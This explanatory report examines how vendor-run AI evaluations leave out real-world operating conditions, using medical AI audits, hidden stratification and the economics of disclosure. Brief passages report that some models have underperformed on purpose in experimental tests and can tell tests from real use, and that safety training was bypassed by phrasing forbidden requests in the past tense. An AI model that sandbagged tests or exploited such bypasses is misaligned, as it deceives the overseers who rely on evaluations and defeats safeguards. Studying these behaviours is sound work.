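# Operating conditions that vendor-run evaluations of AI systems tend to leave out

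## Test conditions, conditions of use and the gap between them

Companies that sell AI systems usually test them before sale under conditions they choose, but customers use them under different conditions. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, reported that the first version of its tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) scored between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip. The tool did worse in other hospitals, scoring 0.65 when *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies covering about 920,000 patients.

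Epic's figure came from a vendor-run evaluation, meaning a test whose cases, setting and scoring the company that makes or sells the system has chosen. An operating condition is any feature of the setting in which people use a system that can change how well it works, such as the hospital, the scanner or the person typing the question. The evaluation–deployment gap is the difference between a system's score in testing and its performance in use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, write it as

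$$R_D(f) - R_B(f)$$

where $R_B(f)$ is the performance of a model $f$ on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and $R_D(f)$ is its performance in deployment. If higher scores are better, a negative number means that the system does worse in use than in the test.

A gap may have causes other than the vendor's choice of conditions. Outside researchers may define the outcome differently, or patients and medical practice may have changed since the test. Some systems show almost no gap. Epic's index for predicting when a patient will deteriorate scored 0.79 in the outside studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, against 0.80 in Epic's own. For the second version of its sepsis tool, released in 2022, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured 0.82 to 0.92 at four US health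 systems. All four had first tuned the model on their own past records, which brings the conditions of development closer to those of use.

For general-purpose systems such as chatbots, the broadest assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In their view, tests more often overstate a system's performance than understate it, because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those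 of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have underperformed in experimental tests, so a score can also understate what a model can do.

### Kinds of operating condition

Most of the conditions that matter fall into eight categories. Unless another source is cited below, the examples come from Bengio and colleagues.

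- Users: physicians wrote and reviewed the questions in one medical benchmark that Raman and colleagues examined, whereas patients write their own.
- Quality and language of inputs: in an evaluation across 83 languages, models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources.
- Site and equipment: one lung-nodule detector approved in Japan had a sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon's, according to *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*.
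- Length of session: OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to catch risk that emerges over time, which a test made of single messages cannot contain.
- Serving software and tools, the programs that stand between a model and its user: Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces worse answers in the company's coding products to three changes that left its interface for outside developers unaffected.
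- Hostile use: people could get past some models' safety training by putting a forbidden request in the past tense.
- Rare events: an unexpected pop-up advertisement could derail an AI agent's whole task.
- The human decision that follows the output: a model's accuracy when it works alone is a poor guide to how well a person and the model do together.

These categories overlap. A single conversation can involve four of them, as when a patient describes symptoms badly over several messages and then ignores the advice.

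### Untested, unreported or averaged away

When a vendor's results don't mention a condition, the vendor may never have tested it. The benchmark with the physicians' questions contained only single prompts that included all the relevant facts, so its scores don't directly measure how a model performs when the facts come out slowly in conversation. Vendors do not always know that they have left something out. In September 2025 Anthropic explained a period of poor answers from its Claude models and admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in a passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

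A vendor may also have tested a condition without publishing the result. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale and found no demographic description of the study population for 95.5% of them. They worked largely from the agency's published decision summaries and warn that these may omit material the company submitted. Their percentage therefore measures public reporting, and the share of devices never tested across demographic groups could be much lower.

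Published research has a similar gap. *Current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies of products on the market. Of these, 392 broke down their patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 also reported the product's performance in each group. Most of the other 315 presumably had the data to do the same. Publishing those results would take little extra work, whereas an untested condition requires a new test.

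The remaining possibility is that the vendor tested the condition but reported the result only as part of an average. Medical imaging researchers call this problem hidden stratification. A category such as "collapsed lung" contains distinct kinds of case, and a system may do well on one kind and badly on another. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) points out that the larger subsets can dominate a measure computed over the whole test set.

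The standard example is a research model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, examined in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The model scored 0.87 on the same scale as Epic's tool. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected how well the model detected cases that doctors had already found.

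An average can hide failures even when a test includes equal numbers of each kind of case. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five openly available models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with the same number of cases for each of seven findings. The most accurate model overall, at 70%, detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, but only 38% of collapsed lungs. Even the 95% overstates its ability, because the model also reported atelectasis on about 68% of the X-rays that did not show it. Two other models found none of the 432 collapsed lungs and wrote fluent descriptions of healthy lungs. Neither of these studies was vendor-run, so they show how much an average can conceal but not how often vendors' averages conceal as much.

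### What a buyer can calculate

An overall score is a weighted average. If $w_c$ is the share of cases that fall under condition $c$, and $s_c$ is the system's score in that condition, then

$$S = \sum_c w_c \, s_c$$

A device might score 95% in condition A and 70% in condition B. If 5% of test cases fall under B and the rest under A, its overall score is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70 = 93.75%. If 40% of a clinic's cases fall under B, its score there is 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 70 = 85%. The error rate in the clinic is then more than twice the rate in the test (15% versus 6.25%), even though the device is the same and nobody has misreported anything.

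Suppose now that the vendor never tested B. The clinic knows that A contributes 0.60 × 95 = 57 points and that B contributes between 0 and 40. Performance therefore lies between 57% and 97%, and the published score can't narrow that range. The table compares this with the other things a vendor might publish about the same device.

| What the vendor publishes | What a clinic with 40% B can conclude |
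|---|---|
| 95% in A and 70% in B | 85% |
| 93.75% overall, with 5% of cases from B | between 59% and 96% |
| 95% in A, with B untested | between 57% and 97% |
| 93.75% overall, and nothing about the mix | between 37.5% and 97.5% |

The second row is nearly as uninformative as the third. The test had so few B cases that they barely affect the average, so the device could have failed on every one. The bottom row has the widest range because the clinic cannot rule out that the test contained only B cases.

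A statement of test conditions is a published account of which operating conditions a test covered, in what proportions, and which it left out. It moves the clinic out of the bottom row, but not to the top row, which also requires the score in each condition. Without those scores, the proportions are more useful the closer the test's mix is to the clinic's. If the vendor had drawn 30% of its cases from B, the device would have scored 87.5% overall, and the clinic could have placed its own performance between 83% and 89%. If the vendor had drawn 40% from B, the same share as the clinic, the overall score would have matched the clinic's own performance.

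Walston and colleagues turn the same reasoning on published averages. If a group makes up a share $x$ of the cases, the lowest score it can have, given an overall score $S$, is

$$S_{min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

For one widely studied chest X-ray product, the published sensitivities averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of patients on average. Sensitivity among women could be as low as 66% and the average would still be 84%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, sensitivity could be zero. (Strictly, the calculation should use the group's share of the patients who have the disease, but Walston and colleagues use its share of all patients.) These are the lowest values the average allows, and nobody has shown that the product performs this badly for any group.

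Separate scores have limits too. The clinic has to know its own mix of cases and assume that the vendor's 70% score on B cases would hold for its own B cases. Small groups also give noisy scores. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study of tuberculosis detection needs at least 139 infected patients of each sex to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points. If a tenth of patients have the disease, the study needs about 2,800 people in all. Of the 21 datasets they checked, 14 probably had too few patients for a comparison by sex. Finally, the simple average works for counts of right and wrong answers, but it may not work for the 0-to-1 scores in the sepsis and chest-drain examples, which come from comparing pairs of patients.

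Some conditions concern what people do with an answer, and the mix of cases in a test set is little help with those. Raman and colleagues split one large gap into parts by changing one condition at a time. Chatbots identified the right medical condition in 95% of cases when physicians wrote the prompts. The figure fell to 83% with prompts from patients, to 64% with several messages back and forth, and to 34% in a trial where real users drew their own conclusions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes of the first two drops depend on the order of the changes, and the numbers come from a single trial. But a better set of test conversations could have revealed about 31 of the 61 percentage points lost. The other 30 were lost after the model had answered, and finding them took an experiment with people.

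The same researchers propose a form, the BenchmarkCard, that comes close to a statement of test conditions. The test's designer answers factual questions: who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether they consist of one message or several, whether the test treats the model's output as the final decision, and what outcome it measures. A prospective user then marks whether each answer holds where the system will be used. For the medical benchmark just described, most of the marks are "no". Nobody has yet tested whether such cards change what buyers do.

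### Conditions outside the intended use

No vendor can test everything. OpenAI conceded in July 2026 that its test conditions "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use". Some omissions are also justified. A company that sells an X-ray reader labelled for adults has no reason to test it on infants, because a poor result on infants would be irrelevant to a buyer who follows the label. Medical regulators apply the same principle. Approval, as Walston and colleagues note, indicates that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but this does not mean it is safe for every group of patients within that use.

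A tool's intended use also matters when judging outside studies. Epic's tool for predicting hospital readmission scored 0.73 in the company's own test but 0.51, about the level of chance, among 467 patients receiving outpatient antibiotic treatment. Patel and colleagues consider that study seriously open to bias because it covered such a specific group. It would be unfair to hold the whole difference against Epic unless the company had offered the tool for such patients. Patel and colleagues had no comparable objection to the studies of the first sepsis tool, which covered hospital admissions in general.

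The vendor sets the conditions of use and can set them to exclude the hard cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this sensible advice, leaving out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour. This removed between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At the alert threshold they used for comparison, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, it caught about 54% at the system with the fewest exclusions and 42% at the one with the most. A hospital deciding how far to rely on the alerts would want these lower figures, and can calculate them only because Wong and colleagues published the exclusion and its size.

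## Three views on whether vendors should have to state their test conditions

Some people want the law to require vendors to publish their test conditions. Others think such a requirement would mislead buyers or cost more than it is worth. A third group thinks buyers cannot learn enough from any account of a pre-release test, and would put the effort into independent testing or evidence from real use. Much of the theory comes from economists and lawyers writing about apples, mortgages and aspirin, and only some of it applies to AI systems.

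### The case for a legal duty

A vendor knows its test conditions because it chose them. A hospital can measure how a system performs on its own scanners, but it can't find out by measurement which scanners the vendor used. Many buyers do no testing of their own. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on published results, partly because this requires no computing resources of their own.

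Reuel and colleagues compared how 186 developer reports published at model release and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, covered matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias and differences in performance between groups more rigorously. But only developers can report with authority where their data came from or what a model cost, and interviews with them indicated that such disclosures get low priority unless sales or legal compliance depend on them. The study concludes that policy should mandate transparency from developers. The contents of a private test are also known only to the vendor, though the study did not examine operating conditions.

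The case for requiring vendors to state their test conditions depends on buyers not treating silence as bad news. If buyers did, vendors would disclose the conditions voluntarily. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets in which sellers know more than buyers, warns that developers can choose what to include in a voluntary model card (a short document published with a model), and that withholding information is profitable where no enforceable rule prevents it. Classic economic theory predicts instead that withholding information is unprofitable even without such a rule.

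### Why silence might give a vendor away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller whose boxes hold anything up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but doesn't have to state it. If a box has no label, a buyer should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples inside could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the seller writes "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. When buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

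Grossman thought it fairly obvious that many competing sellers would disclose everything. The best sellers disclose to set themselves apart, which lowers the average quality of those who don't. The next best then disclose too, and so on until only the worst have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman's more surprising claim was that a monopolist would also disclose everything.

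Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal each of them. The proof is short. Let $\theta$ be the product's quality, $x$ everything the salesman knows and $r(x)$ what he reports. He could always report everything, so his actual report must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product:

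$$E[\theta \mid x] \le E[\theta \mid r(x)]$$

Buyers who understand the salesman's strategy are right on average, so their average opinion across all the products he might be selling equals the average opinion his full data would earn. If one of these opinions never exceeds the other and their averages match, the two must be equal in every case, so no salesman gets a better opinion than his full data would earn.

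On this reasoning, if a vendor published no results for Canon scanners, a hospital that uses them would pay only what it would pay for a product that fails on them. A vendor whose product worked on Canon scanners would do better to publish the results.

### Where the argument breaks down

Grossman and Milgrom both stated their assumptions clearly, but AI products fit those assumptions badly. Anyone who buys a box of apples can count them afterward, and Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A hospital has no comparable way to check that a vendor has reported all its test runs.

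*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) works out what happens when buyers can't tell whether a seller has left data out, or how much data it had to begin with. The seller's best strategy is roughly to claim a certain quality, possibly an inflated one, and then publish a large body of evidence that looks like what a product of that quality would produce. Buyers then learn less from published data, although the loss is smaller when good and bad products produce sharply different evidence.

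Buyers also have limited attention. In a second version of his model, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only $k$ facts out of $N$, and the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable. The buyer assumes that the facts she did not hear are no better than the worst one she did, so she isn't fooled. But she learns less than she would from full disclosure, and she doesn't choose which facts she hears. A page of benchmark scores can work in much the same way.

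The most important assumption here is that buyers know the seller has the information. In Grossman's example, they know the seller has counted the apples. Buyers of an AI system can't be sure the vendor has the information, since it may be silent only because it never ran the test.

Suppose a system is equally likely to score 90%, 70% or 50% in some condition, and buyers value a system at the score they expect. If every vendor has tested the condition, those that scored 90% publish. Buyers then expect an average of 60% from the rest, so those that scored 70% publish too, and buyers can tell that the silent vendors scored 50%.

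Now suppose that half of all vendors never ran the test. A silent vendor may be an untested one, with an expected score of 70%, or one that tested and scored 50%. Untested vendors outnumber those that scored 50% by three to one, so buyers expect a silent vendor to score (3 × 70 + 50) / 4 = 65%. Because buyers can't tell the two kinds apart, a vendor that scored 50% gains 15 points in their estimate by staying silent, and an untested vendor loses five.

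| Vendor | Score buyers expect if all vendors test | Score buyers expect if half test | Score buyers expect if half test and all must state whether they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, scored 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Tested, scored 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Tested, scored 50% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Never tested | none exist | 65% | 70% |

In the last column, the law requires vendors to state their test conditions but lets them keep their scores private. This restarts the unravelling, because buyers can now see that a vendor ran the test and withheld the result. A fairly modest rule could therefore have a large effect, provided that buyers infer that a withheld score is probably poor.

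Laboratory evidence suggests that many buyers would not be suspicious enough of a silent vendor. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and decided whether to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool once in several years presumably gets little such feedback, though unlike the players it can employ people to question vendors' claims. The experiment shows that unravelling can fail even in a very simple setting, but it doesn't measure how far real buyers of AI systems overrate a silent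 vendor.

### The case against compulsion

Requiring vendors to report truthfully may achieve little if they can choose how to present the information. In another experiment by the same three economists, *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to tell the truth but could choose how complicated to make their reports. They made them complicated more than half the time. This benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading complicated reports, perhaps because they did not suspect the senders' motive or because they overestimated their ability to understand such reports.

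In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), make the broadest case against compulsory disclosure. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in three US states and reviewed the research on whether such rules work, in fields from consumer credit to consent for surgery. They argue that a rule succeeds only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies supply it in a usable form, and readers find it, understand it and act on it, and they think all of this rarely happens.

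Some of their best examples involve people who were trying to help. European Union guidelines told drug makers to call a side effect "common" if it occurs in 1–10% of people who take the medicine. Patients took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%. The doctors' error matters more for AI, since vendors of medical systems sell to professionals. The US Federal Reserve published pamphlets to help lenders comply with its rules on describing loans, but the pamphlets did not comply with those rules.

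Companies that would rather not disclose can meet a disclosure requirement while revealing little. When US health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the incentives might affect treatment, and many presented them as rewards for better care. An AI vendor required to list untested conditions could write that "performance may vary across clinical settings", which is true of every product on the market. A vendor that fears penalties has an incentive to list everything instead. Ben-Shahar and Schneider list about two dozen side effects of a drug, ask which ones a doctor should mention, and then reveal that the drug is aspirin. A list of an AI system's possible operating conditions would be far longer.

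Even a good form has to compete with all the others. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the pair's later book, describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned a mortgage disclosure that then scored well in its laboratory tests. Real borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they close on a loan, and the Bureau's is one of them. (The form, in other words, had an evaluation–deployment gap of its own.)

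Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe drawbacks of disclosure rules that lawmakers tend to miss. Collecting information and drafting forms costs a small company about as much as a large one, so the rules favour incumbents. A company that has formally disclosed a harsh contract term is also harder to challenge in court, because it can no longer be accused of hiding the term. A hospital that signed for a document listing "paediatric scans: not tested" might find it harder to complain later.

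A further objection is that some test details should stay secret. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends detailed reporting of independent tests, but makes the detail "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". A list of attacks that a vendor never tried would be useful to an attacker. Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because later models may learn the answers in training, and OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. Neither concern is a strong reason to withhold a statement that 5% of a device's test scans came from Canon machines. The commercial objection is harder to judge from outside. Ben-Shahar and Schneider quote the head of an association of American health insurers, who protested that there were over 100,000 ways to pay doctors, that the systems were "very proprietary"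 and that plans changed them all the time. An AI vendor that updates its product every few weeks could similarly complain that a statement would be hard to keep current.

The example with three scores gives opponents of mandatory disclosure another argument. Under voluntary disclosure, a vendor that runs the test can expect a valuation of 90%, 70% or 65%, an average of 75%, compared with 65% if it doesn't run the test. Testing is worth ten points because the vendor can hide a bad result. If vendors must state what they tested, the average after testing falls to 70%, the same as for an untested vendor, so the incentive to test disappears. Some of it would return if buyers who dislike uncertainty paid less for an untested product, and a vendor may also want the results in order to improve its system. But a rule that covers only tests already run still discourages testing. *Inference from Selectively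 Disclosed Data* leaves open how sellers would decide how much data to gather when gathering it costs money.

How much of this applies to AI depends on the buyer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with inexperienced people who face an unfamiliar decision. They accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it, and that very simple information can work, such as the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. A hospital's purchasing team is better placed than a mortgage borrower to use a table of test conditions, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night is probably worse placed than the borrower. In 2010 the pair denied claiming that disclosure can never work, but in 2014 Ben-Shahar wrote that it "does not work, cannot be fixed". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a response to their book, objects that they overreach and ignore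 many cases where compulsory disclosure seems to work. *When Life Gives You AI* cites nutrition labels as one such case.

### Independent testing and evidence from use

Some people doubt that a fuller account of the test conditions would solve the problem, because a vendor's test can't include everything that matters. The medical chatbot trial supports this view, since about half of the lost accuracy depended on what users did with the answers. A buyer who read a complete statement of the test conditions would have learned that no users took part, but not how much accuracy would drop.

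Most who argue this way want other evidence as well as disclosure. Reuel and colleagues call for stronger independent evaluation and a shared system for collecting its results, as well as a mandate for developers. OpenAI also describes outside tests as "additional evidence". It wants standards for such tests to require a description of the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the computing budget and the checks the evaluator made. But it does not propose a legal duty for vendors to describe their own tests in the same way.

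Outside testing doesn't remove the need to state conditions, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A reader who knows the score but not the budget can't tell what the model could do with more tokens. Vendors also decide how much access outside testers get. OpenAI gives two evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research, records of its models' intermediate reasoning, which they need to judge whether a model has recognised a test.

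The more radical position is that other evidence should replace compulsory disclosure. Ben-Shahar, who holds a general version of this view, argues that intermediaries who digest information and give advice are "largely substitutes for, not complements to, mandated disclosure" and don't need such disclosure themselves. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people facing a hard choice mostly want advice instead of data, and that markets often supply that advice through customer ratings and expert reviews.

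Neither work is about AI, but the argument adapts well. A hospital choosing a sepsis tool wants to know how it performs in hospitals like its own. It can learn more about that from the pooled score of 0.65 in outside studies of Epic's first model than from a list of the three sites where Epic tested it. But some hospitals had to use the tool before anyone could produce that figure. Grossman noted that buyers know least about new products, which are also the ones most likely to have a single seller.

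Grossman offers another alternative to disclosure. Where quality is too costly to describe or check, the seller can guarantee the product against breakdown, and a seller that refuses to give a full guarantee reveals that it expects breakdowns. An AI vendor could in principle guarantee a minimum accuracy at the customer's site. But Grossman's model assumes that the chance of breakdown depends only on the product's quality. An AI system's accuracy also depends on the customer's mix of cases, so the vendor would have to learn that mix first or charge every customer for the risk of a mix that lowers accuracy.

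### What the disagreement turns on

Whatever the evidence shows, people will disagree about how to weigh a vendor's secrets against a patient's safety, but most of the dispute is about five questions of fact.

1. Do the omissions form a pattern? If vendors in a field keep leaving out the same few conditions, a short rule can name them and buyers have only a few facts to absorb. If the omissions are haphazard, a rule has to be either vague or very long, and the objections about aspirin apply.
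2. Do the missing conditions change results? A condition that barely moves the score isn't worth a line on a form, let alone a law.
3. Does interest or difficulty cause the omissions? A vendor that is sitting on a bad result can publish it at little cost, and compulsion would bring it out. If the vendor never ran the test because it was too hard or expensive, a duty to disclose produces only the words "not tested", and money for testing might achieve more.
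4. Can evidence from use take the place of disclosure? This depends on how soon the evidence arrives, who collects it, and whether it reveals the conditions under which a system failed or only that it failed.
5. Does compulsion work? Vendors would have to comply in substance, and buyers would have to choose differently as a result. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements for long enough to build up a record before it repealed the rule, and researchers have studied older disclosure rules in other fields.

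## Medical devices: the studies behind clearance and results at new hospitals

The FDA publishes a summary for each AI device it clears, so outsiders can count what vendors report about their tests. By the end of 2025 the agency had authorised 1,430 such devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an article on AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists.

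Nearly all of these devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the vendor argues that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance document, the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory testing is often enough to show equivalence, and the agency considers that demanding clinical data in those cases would breach its duty to impose the least burdensome requirements. The predicate can be fairly different from the new device. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a survey of products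 for intensive care, names three whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

Federal rules also set the contents of the public summary (eCFR, *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*). The vendor must identify the predicate, describe the device and state its intended use. If the clearance decision is also based on performance data, the vendor must add "a brief discussion" of the tests, including a description of the people tested "where applicable". The rules don't require the number of hospitals, the make of the equipment or separate results for different groups of patients. A vendor can therefore comply while leaving out most of the conditions a buyer would want to know.

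### What four audits found in the public records

*Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarises the team's 2021 audit of all 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices, including all 54 that the researchers rated as high-risk, the vendors reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on data collected before anyone used it. The other four had a prospective study, which collects and evaluates data while the device is in use. A retrospective study can't show how doctors respond to the output. Wu and colleagues give the example of doctors who rely on a support tool to make the primary diagnosis.

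Their most quoted finding is that 93 of the 130 devices had no public record of testing at more than one site. Vendors stated the number of sites for 41 devices, of which four were tested at one site and eight at two. Four of the 93 therefore had a disclosed single-site test, and for the other 89, nobody outside the company and the agency could tell how many sites were used. Sample sizes were missing for 59 devices, and the median among the rest was 300. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance by demographic group.

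Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 devices from 1995 to July 2023. They found the number of study sites for only 127 devices, and the median was four. The median sample size was 300. Vendors reported performance by subgroup for 60 devices, usually by sex or age, and by skin tone for only one.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for telling whether a study was not done or just not reported. It examined 903 devices listed by August 2024. Vendors reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that they had done none for 218, and did not say for 180. If the public records are accurate, between 24% (only the 218) and 44% (the 218 and all of the 180) of the devices had no such study.

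Some of those products may not need a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues mention software that generates work lists and links scans in a hospital's image archive. But products that interpret images can also reach the market without a clinical study. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of applications reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate.

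Vendors often left out details of the studies they reported. Of the 505 studies, 259 had no stated design, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised. Information on sex subgroups was available for 145 and on age subgroups for 117. Sensitivity, a basic measure for a diagnostic tool, was public for 183 devices, about a fifth of all 903.

The largest audit, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), looked for stronger evidence by matching every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025 to records in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, and to published research. It linked 34 devices to registered trials, 12 to posted results and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

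Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as their main measure, and three measured a process such as workflow efficiency. Only three measured something patients would notice directly, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. The paper calls all 34 trials prospective, but one of its tables classifies four as retrospective.

These trials also left out many of the people hospitals treat. Almost all excluded children, and they often excluded pregnant women and people who don't speak English. Nine reported subgroup results, none of them by language. Cajas Ordóñez pointed out in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that a third of radiology trials (one of three) and 42% of cardiovascular trials (five of 12) excluded pregnant women. Some exclusions may match the product's labelled use, but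 the audit did not check this.

| Audit | Devices | What the public record lacks | Are tests missing, or reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130, authorised 2015–2020 | More than one site (93 devices); a prospective study (126) | Mostly reports for sites; probably tests for prospective studies |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared 1995–2023 | Number of sites (564); demographics (660); performance by subgroup (631) | Reports, with an unknown number of missing tests |
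| Windecker and colleagues | 903, listed by August 2024 | Any clinical study (398); among the 505 reported studies, information by sex (360) or age (388) | Tests for 218 devices; unclear for 180; mostly reports for subgroups |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, authorised by December 2025 | A linked registered trial (1,323); a trial of patient outcomes (1,354) | Probably both |

Vendors repeatedly omit the number of hospitals, the makeup of the patients, results for separate groups, and what happens when clinicians use the device. This favours a short disclosure rule, since a form could list all four in a few lines. But auditors only find the omissions they look for, and none of the four audits counted how often vendors named the scanners or cameras used in testing, although equipment is one of the more obvious differences between hospitals.

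*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, which scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, offers a little evidence on equipment. All 14 sets of documentation specified what kind of input the product accepts, but only two named the instruments or devices involved in developing the algorithm. A hospital could therefore tell whether the software would accept its scans, but usually not whether its scanner resembled those used in development.

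Reporting of patients' race or ethnicity may be improving. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 included this information. An older audit, cited in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, found 3.6%. The two teams may have counted differently, and most of the 2024 summaries still omitted this information.

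### Unpublished studies and devices without AI

Lin and colleagues warn that their own figures may be affected by material missing from public summaries, which is a good objection to all four audits. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA updated its list of AI devices in July 2025, it released summaries but omitted most of what companies had submitted. The agency also says its reviewers see more than the public can. In a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, it said its review includes "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity" in light of each device's intended use and technology.

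The trial count of 34 is especially likely to be too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages and acknowledge that they could not open all of these pages in full. The FDA also accepts changes to a summary only until it makes its decision, so a trial that a vendor started after clearance would not normally appear there. The researchers' references include a randomised trial of AI-supported mammogram reading, and a trial like that would be counted only if the product's summary page linked to it. Their separate search for published outcome studies partly makes up for this, but it was automated and depended on the names of devices and manufacturers.

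The headline figure of three devices counts those for which this search found a public test of patient outcomes. Vendors may have tested some of the other 1,354 without publishing the results. The researchers accept this and told AuntMinnie that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", but they object that clinicians can't read the non-public evidence. A hospital deciding what to buy can't use an unpublished test, even if the vendor ran it on the hospital's own make of scanner.

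Another objection is that the gaps in evidence may have nothing to do with AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary devices, and the available evidence suggests that ordinary devices have much the same gaps. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, has noted that most 510(k) applications contain no clinical data. The National Center for Health Research's *Medical Devices Lack Safety Evidence, Study Finds* describes an audit of 50 moderate- to high-risk devices cleared over five years, 42 of which had no publicly available scientific evidence of the kind a 1990 law calls for.

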